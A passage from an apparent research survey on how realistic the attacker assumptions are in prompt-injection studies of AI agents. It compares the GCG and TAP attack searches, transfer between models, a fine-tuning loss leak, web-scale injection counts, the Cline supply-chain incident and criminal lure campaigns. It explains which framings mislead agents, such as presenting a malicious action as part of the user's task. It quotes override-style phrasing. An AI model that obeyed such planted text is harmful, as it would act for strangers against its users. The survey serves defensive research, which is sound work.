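The entry points look less realistic. In 56.8% of the papers that could be classified this way, the attack came in through the user's request or the system prompt. That suits a jailbreak, but an outsider attacking somebody else's agent can't normally write in either place. Shahriar and colleagues suspect that researchers favor these entry points for convenience, since an experiment on the user's request needs no tools, memory or second agent. They suspect convenience also explains the popularity of black-box attacks, which require no weights or training pipeline. Researchers also usually test OpenAI's GPT models, most of which have secret weights, so they may have assumed a more realistic attacker only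 because they lacked access to the weights themselves.

Both surveys cover only the academic literature. Chu, whose own survey includes 116 papers, warns that such searches systematically miss hacker conference talks, vendors' security advisories and red-team reports. One would expect to find attacks on deployed products in those sources.

Some recent papers state whom their attacker represents, which is useful because the label "white-box" alone could describe either an auditor or a criminal. *AgentXploit* (2026) gives an automated tester the agent's full source code and configuration. It states that this access matches an authorised audit before release, not a typical outside attacker, and that finding a possible attack path in the code doesn't prove that anyone could exploit it.

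### Which assumptions agents have made more realistic

Assumptions about how the attacker reaches the model have improved the most. A gradient attack on a spam filter requires model details that the owner keeps secret, whereas an agent that handles email or browses the web routinely takes in text from strangers. Assuming query access is also easier to justify for an agent sold to the public than for the systems in the 2023 survey, more than a third of which allowed no queries. It is still a strong assumption for an agent that a company runs only for its own staff.

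The attackers' methods have become more realistic too. In 16 of the 37 papers that Wang and colleagues collected, the attacker wrote the text by hand. The contest winners similarly relied on their own expertise.

Papers still often assume that attackers get more feedback than they realistically would. Some of the black-box attacks in that collection need only the model's written output, but others depend on the agent's logs, the contents of its memory or the messages that agents send each other. An attacker could see these on their own copy of the agent, but usually not on the victim's. Assumptions about the attacker's knowledge of the task are harder to assess, because Wang and colleagues record each attack's surface, victim, goal, capability and visibility, but not whether the attacker knows what the user asked. The attacker knew the user's request in three of the four black-box papers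 from 2026 compared earlier.

Reporting of attack budgets has improved only slightly. Of the 86 threat papers that Shahriar and colleagues reviewed, 14 report how many tokens or how much time an attack takes. That is a larger share than the three in 88 that gave a cost in money a few years earlier, but token counts still leave out the attacker's labour. Work on jailbreaks has the same weakness. *Fair ASR* (2026) observes that many evaluations use the same test questions and judge but let each attack keep its original search settings, so one attack may get far more tries than another. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives competing attacks equal numbers of queries, on the grounds that real attackers pay for queries and risk detection when they repeat suspicious ones. This makes the attacks comparable but doesn't establish whether real attackers would get that many tries.

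Most tests also still simplify the system around the model, which can make attacks look easier or harder than they are. A test bench without Facebook's outer layers would make an attack look easier. Simulated tools can have the opposite effect. Shahriar and colleagues cite a benchmark, RAS-Eval, that exposed 32 kinds of failure when agents used real tools and only 16 in simulation.

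## Attackers who hold the model's weights or can query it

White-box and query-only attackers can both test and refine an attack before sending it. An attacker with the weights can calculate how close a failed text came to working, while one who can only send queries has to judge this from the model's replies.

### Two ways to search for an attack

The best-known search that uses the weights is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They built it for jailbreaks. The attacker chooses a target output, usually the first words of a compliant answer, because a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. For an attacker's text *x*, target output *y* and context *c*, the search lowers the loss

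L(*x*) = −log P(*y* | *c*, *x*),

which approaches zero as the model becomes certain to produce *y*.

Each step starts by computing the gradient, which estimates how replacing the token at each position in *x* would change the loss. The algorithm uses these estimates to shortlist promising replacements, picks a random batch from the shortlist, and runs the model on each one to get its true loss. It keeps the best and repeats. Running the model is necessary because the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and replacing a token is a much larger one.

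The attacker needs the weights only to make the shortlist. The check requires the probability of an output the attacker has chosen, and some services have revealed such probabilities.

TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) is the tree search mentioned earlier, in which one language model writes versions of an attack, another grades the agent's responses, and the best versions go on to the next round. It doesn't need gradients or probabilities, and any capable model can write the attacks. Getting enough access to the target is difficult, because the attacker has to run the agent on a suitable task and see its replies and tool calls, which outsiders can do only on their own copy.

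The table compares the two methods as Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr adapted them to agents in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. The candidate counts follow from their settings.

| | GCG | TAP |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing changes | Gradients, so the weights | A capable language model |
| Judging a candidate | The probability of a chosen output | The agent's reply and tool calls |
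| Candidates in one search | 204,800 | About 100 at most |
| Text it produces | Mostly unrelated fragments around a plain request | Readable prose |

### Which search works better on agents

Hofer and colleagues chose five user tasks and four injection tasks in each of AgentDojo's four environments, which gives 80 pairs. They ran each search four times from different random starting points, then tried each resulting text six times because an agent's behavior can vary between runs. The targets included Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, and OpenAI's GPT-5, whose weights are secret. The researchers therefore couldn't run GCG on GPT-5, so they attacked it with texts tuned on the open models.

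| Target and type of attack | GCG | TAP |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, a text for each pair | 23.0% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, one text for many tasks | 24.1% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5, a text for each pair | Under 1% (transfer) | 4.5% |
| GPT-5, one text for many tasks | Under 1% (transfer) | 4.7% |

TAP was also faster, with a search for a single pair taking about 0.6 hours, compared with 1.5 hours for GCG on a data-centre GPU. In the office workspace, however, the GCG text did at least as well as TAP for many tasks.

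Hofer and colleagues also report that TAP's text for many tasks broke 30% of the pairs on GPT-5 within four attempts. Each attempt was a new search, and they ran each search's text six times, so a pair could be attacked up to 24 times. The 30% therefore applies to an attacker who can repeat both the search and the delivery. A single delivery of one text succeeds 4.7% of the time on average, so four deliveries could break at most 4 × 4.7% = 18.8% of pairs, even if no two successes fell on the same pair.

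The texts written for individual pairs had almost the same success rate per reading, 4.5%, but broke only about 14% of pairs, so they were more reliable on the pairs they did break. An attacker who knows exactly what the victim will ask might prefer that reliability, while one mailing many strangers would prefer the wider coverage. GPT-5 also resisted in a way that a chatbot benchmark wouldn't reveal, often asking the user a clarifying question instead of acting. This stopped attacks that depended on the agent working alone.

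### Why access to the weights didn't produce the stronger attack

An attacker who holds the weights can also run TAP, so extra access can't make the best available attack weaker. Hofer and colleagues compared two algorithms, TAP and GCG, and several features of GCG limited its performance.

The model's gradients added little to the attack. When researchers replaced GCG's gradient-based shortlist with random tokens and changed nothing else, the success rate on Qwen3-4B in two of the environments was about 33%, compared with 25% for standard GCG. The weights may still have been useful, because the random version used the model's probabilities to choose the best candidate. The result suggests that the attacker needed the loss more than the gradient, which is worrying for closed models because a service can leak the loss without releasing any weights.

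GCG was also more constrained than TAP. It tuned 30 tokens around a fixed statement of the attacker's goal, aiming to make the agent produce a sentence agreeing to carry it out. TAP could build a pretext around the goal. Against Qwen3-4B, a pretext that claimed authority often worked on the first try. GPT-5 mostly ignored claims of authority, and the texts that succeeded against it presented the malicious action as part of the user's own task. A search that swaps one token at a time is unlikely to find a coherent pretext like that.

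The result also depended on the model that wrote the attacks, which for TAP was GPT-5. With the smaller GPT-5-mini, the success rate of TAP's text for many tasks fell from 45.2% to 10.7% on Qwen3-4B, well below GCG's 24.1%. The single-pair version fell only from 44.6% to 36.6% and stayed ahead of GCG. The finding that query-only attacks beat white-box ones therefore depends partly on how well GPT-5 writes attacks, and attackers with a stronger model would probably succeed more often.

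White-box attacks have also improved a good deal. In 2023, Zou and colleagues compared four algorithms with the same access to the same model. Two never produced the exact target output, one produced it in 25% of cases, and GCG produced it in 88%. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that designed new white-box algorithms by recombining and tuning more than 30 published ones. The test target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore injected instructions. The best new algorithm succeeded on all 50 held-out instructions, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method. The agents had developed it on three unrelated models, so the algorithm transferred, but it still needed the target's weights to tune each text. The test also required the model only to print a fixed word, which is much easier to achieve than a tool call with the right account number.

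*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a descendant of that algorithm on 100 AgentDojo cases in which a fixed attack had failed against OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B. The new attack succeeded in half of them with a compute budget of about 2.3 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations per case, which is a few minutes' work for one data-centre GPU. An attack counted as successful if any text found within the budget worked, so the figure isn't comparable with GCG's 24.1%. But it does show that attackers with weights can do more against agents than GCG's weak result in the earlier comparison suggested.

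### What feedback is worth

In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured how much an attacker gains by observing the agent it targets. They trained an attacker model that can inject text at several points while an agent works on one task, adapting each injection based on the agent's response to the previous one. The attacker receives the agent's public messages, tool calls and tool results, and a signal of whether its goal is still unmet, but not the agent's private reasoning or system prompt.

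The researchers froze this attacker and ran it on 1,187 cases against an ordinary Qwen3.5-9B agent, with at most three injections per case. With full feedback, the attacker succeeded in 38.75% of cases. Without a record of the agent's actions or of its own earlier attempts, it succeeded in 29.57%. The rate was 35.97% when the attacker was given a history from a different task, and 36.82% when it saw no updates on the agent's behaviour.

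In a separate run, the same attacker succeeded in 28.56% of cases with only one injection, so three injections without feedback were hardly better than one. The comparison is rough, because the attacker with one injection could still see what the agent had done so far. But it suggests that extra tries help an attacker much more when it can learn from them, and that a threat model that states the number of attempts is incomplete unless it also states what feedback the attacker gets.

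The attacker kept about three quarters of its success without any of this feedback. The drop may overstate the value of feedback, because Zhang and colleagues removed it from an attacker trained to rely on it. An attacker trained without feedback might have learned to write better first attempts. However, every version of the attacker received a specification of the tool calls it had to bring about, which an outsider would lack.

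Feedback from the real target matters most when the target is hard to attack. RL-Hammer, which needs only query access, trains an attacker model by rewarding it for injections that work. Shilov and colleagues used it to attack GPT-5.6-Luna, a closed OpenAI model. The attacker succeeded 36% of the time when trained against Luna itself, but only 1% of the time when trained against GPT-OSS-20B, even though access to that model is unlimited.

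Training directly on the target model doesn't always produce the strongest attacker, though. The paper's own defence adds learned controls that reduce the attention a model pays to untrusted text. Against GPT-OSS-20B with this defence, an attacker trained on the defended model succeeded 3% of the time, while one trained on a version with a weaker defence succeeded 10% of the time. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the first attacker succeeded too rarely in training to learn much about what works. An attacker facing a strong defence may therefore do better to train on an easier model first.

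### Do attacks transfer from one model to another?

In 2023, attacks tuned on open models seemed to work on commercial ones too. Zou and colleagues tuned suffixes on small open models and tried them on commercial chatbots. The suffixes succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude. The researchers suspected that the GPT models were easier targets because Vicuna, one of the open models, had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

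Those were jailbreaks of models that are now long out of date. Hofer and colleagues took GCG injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B and ran them on seven other models. The injections succeeded about 22% to 36% of the time on other Qwen models of up to 235 billion parameters, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fell in between, at 7.7% for the injections tuned on many tasks.

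Attacks in readable prose also transferred poorly, so GCG's use of odd fragments tuned to the details of one model doesn't fully explain the problem. The attacker that Zhang and colleagues trained against Qwen3.5 broke only 10 of 1,187 cases (0.84%) on GPT-5.4, even though it could watch and adapt during each case. The RL-Hammer result on Luna is consistent with this. Because the three experiments used different searches and different targets, a shared quirk is an unlikely explanation.

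Attacks may transfer better from a strong model to a weaker one. The attacker trained on Luna succeeded 87% of the time against GPT-OSS-20B. Hofer and colleagues also tuned their transferred texts on a single model, whereas Zou and colleagues had used several at once, which tends to improve transfer. Open models also keep improving. If the barrier to transfer depends on how capable or well defended the practice model is, it could shrink as the difference between open and closed models does.

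### Who has the weights

A developer who builds an agent on an open-weight model such as Qwen or GPT-OSS should assume that attackers can do everything described above on their own hardware. For a closed model, only thieves and insiders, such as some of the developer's staff, have the weights. But other attackers may have partial access to a closed system, such as a copy of one component or a view of one internal number.

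Gmail is the clearest case of a production system with a public component. It scans attachments with specialised malware detectors, and a small model called Magika helps choose the detector by identifying the file type. Google had published the same Magika weights it used in production. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) adapted GCG to change bytes that don't affect how a file works. Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases across seven common file types. With Gmail's permission, the researchers then sent a malicious PDF past the whole system to their own account. The file also had to pass signature checks and rules about file extensions, so having Magika's weights was not enough by itself.

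Keeping a component's weights secret offers limited protection if an attacker can train a similar model. In tests on a retrained Magika with different weights, attacks tuned on one substitute model and limited to ten changed bytes succeeded 35% of the time, and attacks tuned on several substitutes did nearly as well as direct attacks. Magika is small enough for an attacker to train many imitations, which isn't true of a large language model. Google has since deployed a defended version, against which a well-resourced attacker needs to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

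An agent's harness can have the same weakness if its filter is a public model. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B is an open-weight model that developers can place in front of another model to block unsafe messages. The algorithms in *Claudini* made the filter pass up to 80% of 40 harmful requests as safe, compared with 47.5% for the best earlier algorithm. The model behind the filter may still refuse these requests, but an attacker can test attacks on the filter in private even when that model is closed.

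*Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) found a leak of the second kind. Several companies let customers fine-tune closed models on their own examples, and report a training loss, which measures how far the model's output was from the desired one. This is close to the number that a GCG-style search uses to score candidate attacks. The researchers submitted candidate attacks to Google's fine-tuning service as training examples, with settings that left the model almost unchanged, and used the reported losses to guide a search. Their injections succeeded between 65% and 82% of the time on Gemini models in a standard prompt injection benchmark.

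Anyone who signed up as a developer could have done this, and Labunets and colleagues say the provider couldn't have distinguished their jobs from ordinary ones. The companies had already restricted the output probabilities that their chat services returned, partly to prevent such searches. The researchers reported the leak to Google in November 2024, and in April 2025 Google limited the settings that made it usable. A threat model's description of attacker access can quickly go out of date. One that described Gemini's attackers as seeing only text would have been wrong until Google made that change, even though nobody outside the company had the weights.

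### The record of real attacks

There is little public evidence of criminals using gradients. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues write that real adversaries have used gradients to cause a specific harm on a production system in very few cases, and the incident search by Apruzzese and colleagues, which predates most agents, found none. The usual explanation is that attackers have easier ways to get what they want. The comparison of GCG with TAP supports this explanation for agents, because a capable language model can write injections that work better than GCG's and take less time to produce.

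But there would be little record of attackers using gradients even if some did. The search happens on the attacker's own machine, and the victim sees only the finished text. A string of odd fragments might reveal the use of GCG, but only if the victim found the text and somebody analysed it. Company threat reports don't fill this gap either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes notable operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, all involving misuse of Claude. Someone who tuned an injection on a downloaded model wouldn't have needed Claude and so wouldn't appear there.

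Large-scale querying leaves more evidence, because the provider sees every query. The best-documented cases are distillation campaigns, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese AI companies, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax made more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used commercial proxy services that resell access.

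Later figures are larger. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports Anthropic's accusation that operators affiliated with Alibaba generated 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026. By September, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, Anthropic was attributing to Alibaba over 151 million exchanges between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. These counts come from the company that was attacked, but a joint advisory by NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), supports the general picture. It names six companies and describes millions of requests to several American models.

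This is strong evidence that some real attackers can make hundreds of thousands of queries. The smallest of the three campaigns in Anthropic's February account was nearly as large as one of Hofer and colleagues' GCG searches, and MiniMax's was more than 60 times as large. It is much weaker evidence about people who attack agents, because distillers are companies that stand to save much of the cost of developing a model, while a criminal who wants one person's email has far less to gain. Distillers' queries also look fairly ordinary one at a time, whereas somebody testing injections has to send malicious instructions, which a provider's filters may catch much sooner.

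An injection attacker may not need such a large query budget. A TAP search tests about 100 candidates. Each test may take several runs of the agent, and each run several calls to the model, but the total is still tiny compared with a distillation campaign. For attacks that query the provider's own service, it seems reasonable to assume a budget of thousands of queries. Millions would require a motive and an organisation that few attackers of a single agent have.

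### Rate limits, bans and own copies

When a provider limits queries and closes suspicious accounts, an attacker's query budget is the number of accounts they can get multiplied by the number of queries each account makes before the provider closes it. In the campaigns that Anthropic described in February, accounts averaged about 670 queries each. At that rate, one account would be enough for several hundred test runs, while a search with 204,800 queries would take around 300 accounts.

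Bans therefore add to an attacker's expenses more than they limit its access. Anthropic says that a new account replaced each one it banned, and that one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixing distillation with other customers' requests to hide it. NSA, CISA and FBI describe systems that automatically switched to another route when a provider blocked one, and customers who spread their traffic over several providers so that none would see the whole pattern. An attacker can rent this kind of access from a proxy service without building the network.

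Reducing what each query reveals can be more effective than reducing the number of queries. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) explains that the safeguards restrict access to Claude's reasoning, and that the figure refers to the reasoning tokens that distillers extracted. It doesn't measure how many queries they sent. Google's fix for its fine-tuning service likewise let customers keep submitting jobs but stopped them from matching the reported losses to individual examples.

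Limiting the number of attempts can still help when a target is already hard to attack. Zhang and colleagues tested their best-defended agent with a fixed series of eight attacks on the same 1,187 cases. The first attack succeeded in 3 cases, and at least one of the eight succeeded in 59. A provider that could limit attackers to one attempt would have prevented most of those failures, but only if the attackers could not practise elsewhere.

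Rate limits protect agents built on closed models much better than agents built on open ones, because an attacker can download an open model and practice on that copy. If the victim's agent uses the same open model, rate limits on the agent do almost nothing. If it uses a closed model, the poor transfer results suggest that most of the practice would be wasted, and the attacker has to go back to the provider's service, where limits and bans apply.

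Distillation could weaken that protection. Zou and colleagues suspected that Vicuna and ChatGPT share weaknesses because Vicuna learned from ChatGPT's outputs. If they were right, attacks developed on an open-weight model distilled from Claude might transfer to Claude better than attacks developed on an unrelated model. The evidence so far is slight. Attacks tuned on Alibaba's Qwen3-4B succeeded less than 2% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but that small model came out before the 2026 distillation campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. A useful test would compare how well attacks transfer to Claude from open models released before and after the campaigns.

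## Attackers who can only write text the agent will read

Rate limits and account bans don't stop an attacker who never queries the agent. Anyone who can publish a web page, send an email or report a software bug can put text in front of somebody else's agent, so more people have this data-only access than any other kind. These attackers usually write without knowing what the user asked for, and they rarely see the result. In 2026, two teams searched the public web to find out who attempts such attacks and what they want.

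### Injections on the public web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,387 confirmed injections on 11,722 pages. The researchers searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. They then reviewed the matches to discard tutorials and news articles about the subject. They also searched Censys and Shodan, two services that scan machines connected to the internet.

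Injections are still rare. In Common Crawl, about one page in 124,000 contained one, and those pages came from 285 of 24.8 million hosts. Common Crawl gives the best estimate because the team used the other two services specifically to find more injections.

Site operators placed 78.4% of the injections themselves. Another 20.1% were in material that others had posted on a platform, such as job advertisements, and only 1.4% were in comments and similar contributions. Benchmarks often assume that the attacker inserts a passage into someone else's page or file. A site operator has more power because they control the whole page and can show different versions to different visitors.

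Most of these operators don't seem to be after anyone's money or messages. The categories overlap, but the counts give an idea of what the authors wanted:

| Aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Make the AI produce garbage, such as random numbers | 8,469 |
| Stop it from reusing personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Expose it as a bot, for example by getting it to include a particular word in a form | 3,096 |
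| Make it promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Make it run a damaging command | 157 |
| Make it reveal secrets or its system prompt | 13 |

AgentDojo's attacker wants the agent to send money or leak data. The typical author of a web injection wants a scraper to go away.

The texts are also repetitive, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of them. Some of this repetition may come from organised tooling, which is how the security company Forcepoint interpreted similar repetition in its own research, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. But four of the ten most common templates in the larger collection each appeared on a single host, whose operator had put the same text on hundreds of pages. The writers don't revise their texts much either, so these are what people who test defences call static attacks. Of the affected pages that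 the Internet Archive had also saved a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection.

To test whether the injections work, Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 different ones and had 13 models summarise the pages containing them. Each model received each page in four formats, for 5,200 trials in total.

| Format of the page | Model followed the injection | Model failed to produce a usable answer |
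|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page as displayed | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML, with its markup | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response from the server | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small open-weight models did worst, following 8% of the injections in plain text. Closed models followed an injection in only 5 of 800 trials across all formats. Plain text is the riskiest format because stripping out the markup also removes the signs that a passage was hidden from human readers. Some trials failed to complete, mostly because long pages didn't fit into some models' context. Excluding these trials raises the HTML rate only from 1.1% to about 1.4%, so they don't explain much of the difference between formats.

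The plain-text rate might be an underestimate. About half of the injections are in HTTP headers, which a server sends before the page itself, and a model given only the page's text doesn't receive them. Some of the plain-text trials may therefore have contained no injection. The test also involved no tools, so it can't show how often an agent would have taken a harmful action.

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026) describes a similar search of Common Crawl. Google's researchers searched for known phrases, used Gemini to judge the intent of each passage, and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to influence search results, guidance for AI summaries, and a trap that sends unwelcome agents to a page that never finishes loading. A few injections were meant to steal data or delete the reader's files, but most of these looked like experiments by individual site owners.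 The researchers saw little sign of the advanced techniques that security researchers had published in 2025.

Repeated scans showed a 32% rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't say how many cases that was, so the rise may have been from a very low base. The company expects more and better attacks. It argues that until recently, a hijacked AI system often couldn't carry out a malicious action reliably enough to be worth a criminal's trouble.

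### What a search for known phrases misses

Both teams started from known phrases, so their results are a poor guide to how skilled attackers are. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found tried to replace the model's task outright, but a subtler injection probably wouldn't have contained the phrases they were looking for. The attacks that worked on GPT-5 in Hofer and colleagues' tests presented the malicious action as part of the user's own task. Such text can read as ordinary prose, so a phrase search is most likely to miss the most effective injections. It also misses instructions inside images and most of those in languages other than English.

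Common Crawl also omits private email and sites that require a login or forbid crawlers, including most social media. An attacker targeting a particular victim would have little reason to publish the injection on an open web page when they could send it to the victim.

A site can also hide an injection from crawlers and show it only to agents. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar case. In December 2026, a developer found that Alibaba's cloud service was answering some of his agent's routine requests with a long block of English text that told the agent to report his login name, his IP address, the agent's own instructions and the tools it could use. The text appeared only when a request carried the exact identifier of Alibaba's official command-line tool, so a crawler would never have seen it. Requests with a slightly altered identifier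 got ordinary error messages.

Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the text, called it a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, and promised to stop returning such countermeasures as prompts. There is no evidence that any agent handed over the data. But the case involved a large company and a service that the developer had chosen to use, and it became known because one customer read the response and investigated. Khodayari and colleagues rightly describe their count as a lower bound, and the true number is unknown.

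### The Cline incident

The fullest public record of an outsider attacking a working agent using only text comes from the project behind Cline, an open-source coding agent. Its developers keep the code on GitHub, where anyone with a free account can open an "issue" to report a problem. On 21 December 2025 they added a second agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Code, to read and respond to new issues. The security researcher Adnan Khan explains in *Clinejection* (2026) that the harness copied each issue's title directly into this agent's prompt, and that the agent was allowed to run commands on the machine it worked on.

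Khan noticed the flaw within days. He reported it to Cline on 1 January 2026 and followed up three times over the next five weeks, but nobody fixed it. To test it safely, he used a copy of the repository and his own Anthropic account. He wrote an issue title that described installing a software package as a necessary preparation, and the agent installed the package in every attempt. The package could run any code its author chose.

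The model in those tests was Claude Opus 4.5, which resisted all but 1.4% of attacks in Anthropic's tests of its Chrome extension. The two results aren't comparable as measurements, but the difference in harness probably matters a lot. The Chrome extension had extra safeguards, and its agent encounters hostile text while reading a web page. Cline's harness put the stranger's words inside the prompt that told the agent what to do, so the model had much less to indicate that they were untrusted.

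Khan's reported tests cover only this first step. He worked out the rest of the attack from how GitHub and Cline's release process operate, and a real attacker then seems to have carried it out. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, reconstructed the events from public archives of GitHub activity. Khan's test copy had been public, so anyone watching his accounts could read his test issues. On 28 January, 12 days before Khan published anything about the flaw, somebody using an account called "glthub-actions", with a lowercase L in place of the first "i", copied the Cline repository. Twelve minutes later they opened an issue on the real project with a title closely modelled on Khan's.

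Khan published his account on 9 February, and Cline removed the vulnerable agent within half an hour. The company also began replacing the tokens (a kind of password) it used to publish its software. On 10 February, an anonymous person wrote to Khan claiming to have working tokens. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had replaced them all. But according to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), staff had deleted the wrong token for npm, the public registry from which developers install JavaScript packages. They had checked their work on a page that showed no active tokens, but that page didn't list the exposed one.

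On 17 February, somebody used that token to publish a tampered version of Cline's command-line tool. According to the maintainers' notice, *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026), the only change was an added script that installed a second program, OpenClaw. The tampered version remained current for about eight hours. It was downloaded about 4,000 times, according to Likhith's *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (2026).

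The attack had four stages, and the attacker needed a different kind of access at each one.

| Stage | Access needed | Already public | Ordinary software weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the issue-reading agent to run a command | A free GitHub account | The agent's prompt and permitted tools, a security company's description of the same type of flaw, and Khan's test issues | Anyone could trigger an agent that was allowed to run commands |
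| Move from the issue-reading job to the nightly release job | Code running in the first job | The configuration of both jobs, and a tool by Khan that automates this step | The two jobs shared a store of reusable files, so one could plant files that the other would load |
| Steal the publishing tokens | Code running in the release job | The fact that this job used the tokens | Tokens for test releases could also publish the real product |
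| Publish the tampered package | The npm token | The original package, which is open source | Cline deleted the wrong token, and npm accepted a release made outside the usual automated process |

Only the first stage needed a language model. The other three depended on weaknesses that would have been just as serious if the attacker had got in some other way, and fixing any one of them could have stopped the attack. Khan similarly says that none of the techniques was new and that the danger came from combining them. The agent gave the attacker an easy way in. Without it, an outsider would have had to get code accepted by the project or take over a maintainer's account.

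The attacker started with data-only access but had several advantages that the label doesn't convey. The configuration was public, so they knew what the agent was told to do and which tools it had. They could also get feedback, because GitHub displays the records of a public project's automated jobs, which Khan had used to monitor them from outside. They could make repeated attempts, and the same account opened and closed several more test issues over the next three days without anyone at Cline intervening. They also had Khan's work to copy from. But nothing suggests that they used gradients, an automated search or special knowledge of the model.

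Some of the links are inferred. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly release jobs failed in a way Khan recognised as typical of his own tool, which suggests that somebody had reached the second stage. He considers the issue-reading agent the most obvious route, but says he can't be sure. The account's files are gone, and Bargury could not recover the code the January issue was meant to run. He attributes both the issue and the tampered package to the same person with high confidence. The evidence for the issue is strong because archives preserved its text, but the evidence that the same person published the package nearly three weeks later is circumstantial.

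Bargury thinks this person was probably hunting for bugs to report rather than committing a crime. The day before the Cline attack, the same account had targeted a test repository that the software company New Relic had invited people to search for flaws. That attempt hid a command in the name of a code branch and did not involve a language model. The person seems to have already been trying to break into automated build systems and to have used prompt injection as another way in.

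People disagree about how much harm the attack did. Cline's maintainers rated its severity as low because OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source agent and the rest of the package was unchanged. Bargury considers the severity as high as it could be. Likhith, whose company sells protection against such attacks, adds that OpenClaw keeps running in the background with access to files and commands, which would be useful to an intruder. The download figure is not a reliable measure of the harm, because one person can download a package several times and automated systems download packages too. The attack did put a stranger's software on other people's machines without their consent, and it most likely began with the title of a bug report.

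### Attempts by criminals since July 2026

In July 2026 the security company Zscaler described two campaigns that planted instructions for agents on fraudulent websites. As Mascellino reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026), one site imitated the documentation of a programming library and told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence to fix an error. The payment went to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and instructed agents to treat it as the real DeBank site.

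The attackers also manipulated search rankings to make agents more likely to find the sites, a step that benchmarks usually skip. The first lure doesn't require the attacker to know the user's request, since it would suit almost any programming task that involved the library.

Zscaler tested both sites with its own agent. Four of 26 models made the payment. Two models accepted the fake DeBank site as real, but only when they had no trusted reference to the real one. Mascellino mentions no victim who lost money.

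*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes an October 2026 email campaign similar to the vendor email used as an example so far. Sublime Security intercepted fake invoices for about $88,000, sent mainly to financial controllers and made to look as if their own executives had approved them. The emails contained instructions, hidden from the recipient, for any agent reading the mailbox to forward the message to an address in the recipient's accounts department. If an agent had complied, the accounts department would have received the invoice from a colleague rather than a stranger.

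These attackers knew something about the organisation, because they based the forwarding address on the recipient's username. They apparently didn't know whether the recipient used an agent, but this hardly mattered, because the visible part of the email was an ordinary fraud aimed at a human reader and adding the hidden text took almost no effort. When Sublime tried the email on several models, some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some recognised it and advised the user to report the message. Trent doesn't report that any agent forwarded an invoice or that any company paid one.

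Attackers may soon be able to buy malicious text instead of writing it themselves. In July 2026, Tarre reported in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* that criminals were advertising injection tools on closed forums. Cybersecurity Dive lists the price as $150 a month for hidden instructions in PDFs, emails, web pages and calendar invitations. Proofpoint, the security company that found the advertisements, calls the methods "still experimental". The advertisements suggest that the sellers expect to find buyers, but they don't show that the tools work or that anyone has used them on a victim.

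If the tools do work, their price would give a realistic attacker more resources than the number of skilled attackers suggests. A subscriber wouldn't have to understand language models, and the seller could spread the cost of practising on popular products over all their customers. A threat model for an email agent should probably allow for an unskilled attacker who has bought text that somebody else has tested.

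None of these cases includes a confirmed loss, and the Cline attack is the only one described here that reached other people's machines. The lack of known victims is weak evidence that there are none. A company might never discover why its agent forwarded an invoice, and the security companies that publish these findings tend to see the attacks they block rather than the ones that succeed. Still, the public evidence does not yet support claims of widespread theft through hidden instructions.

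### Demonstrations on real products

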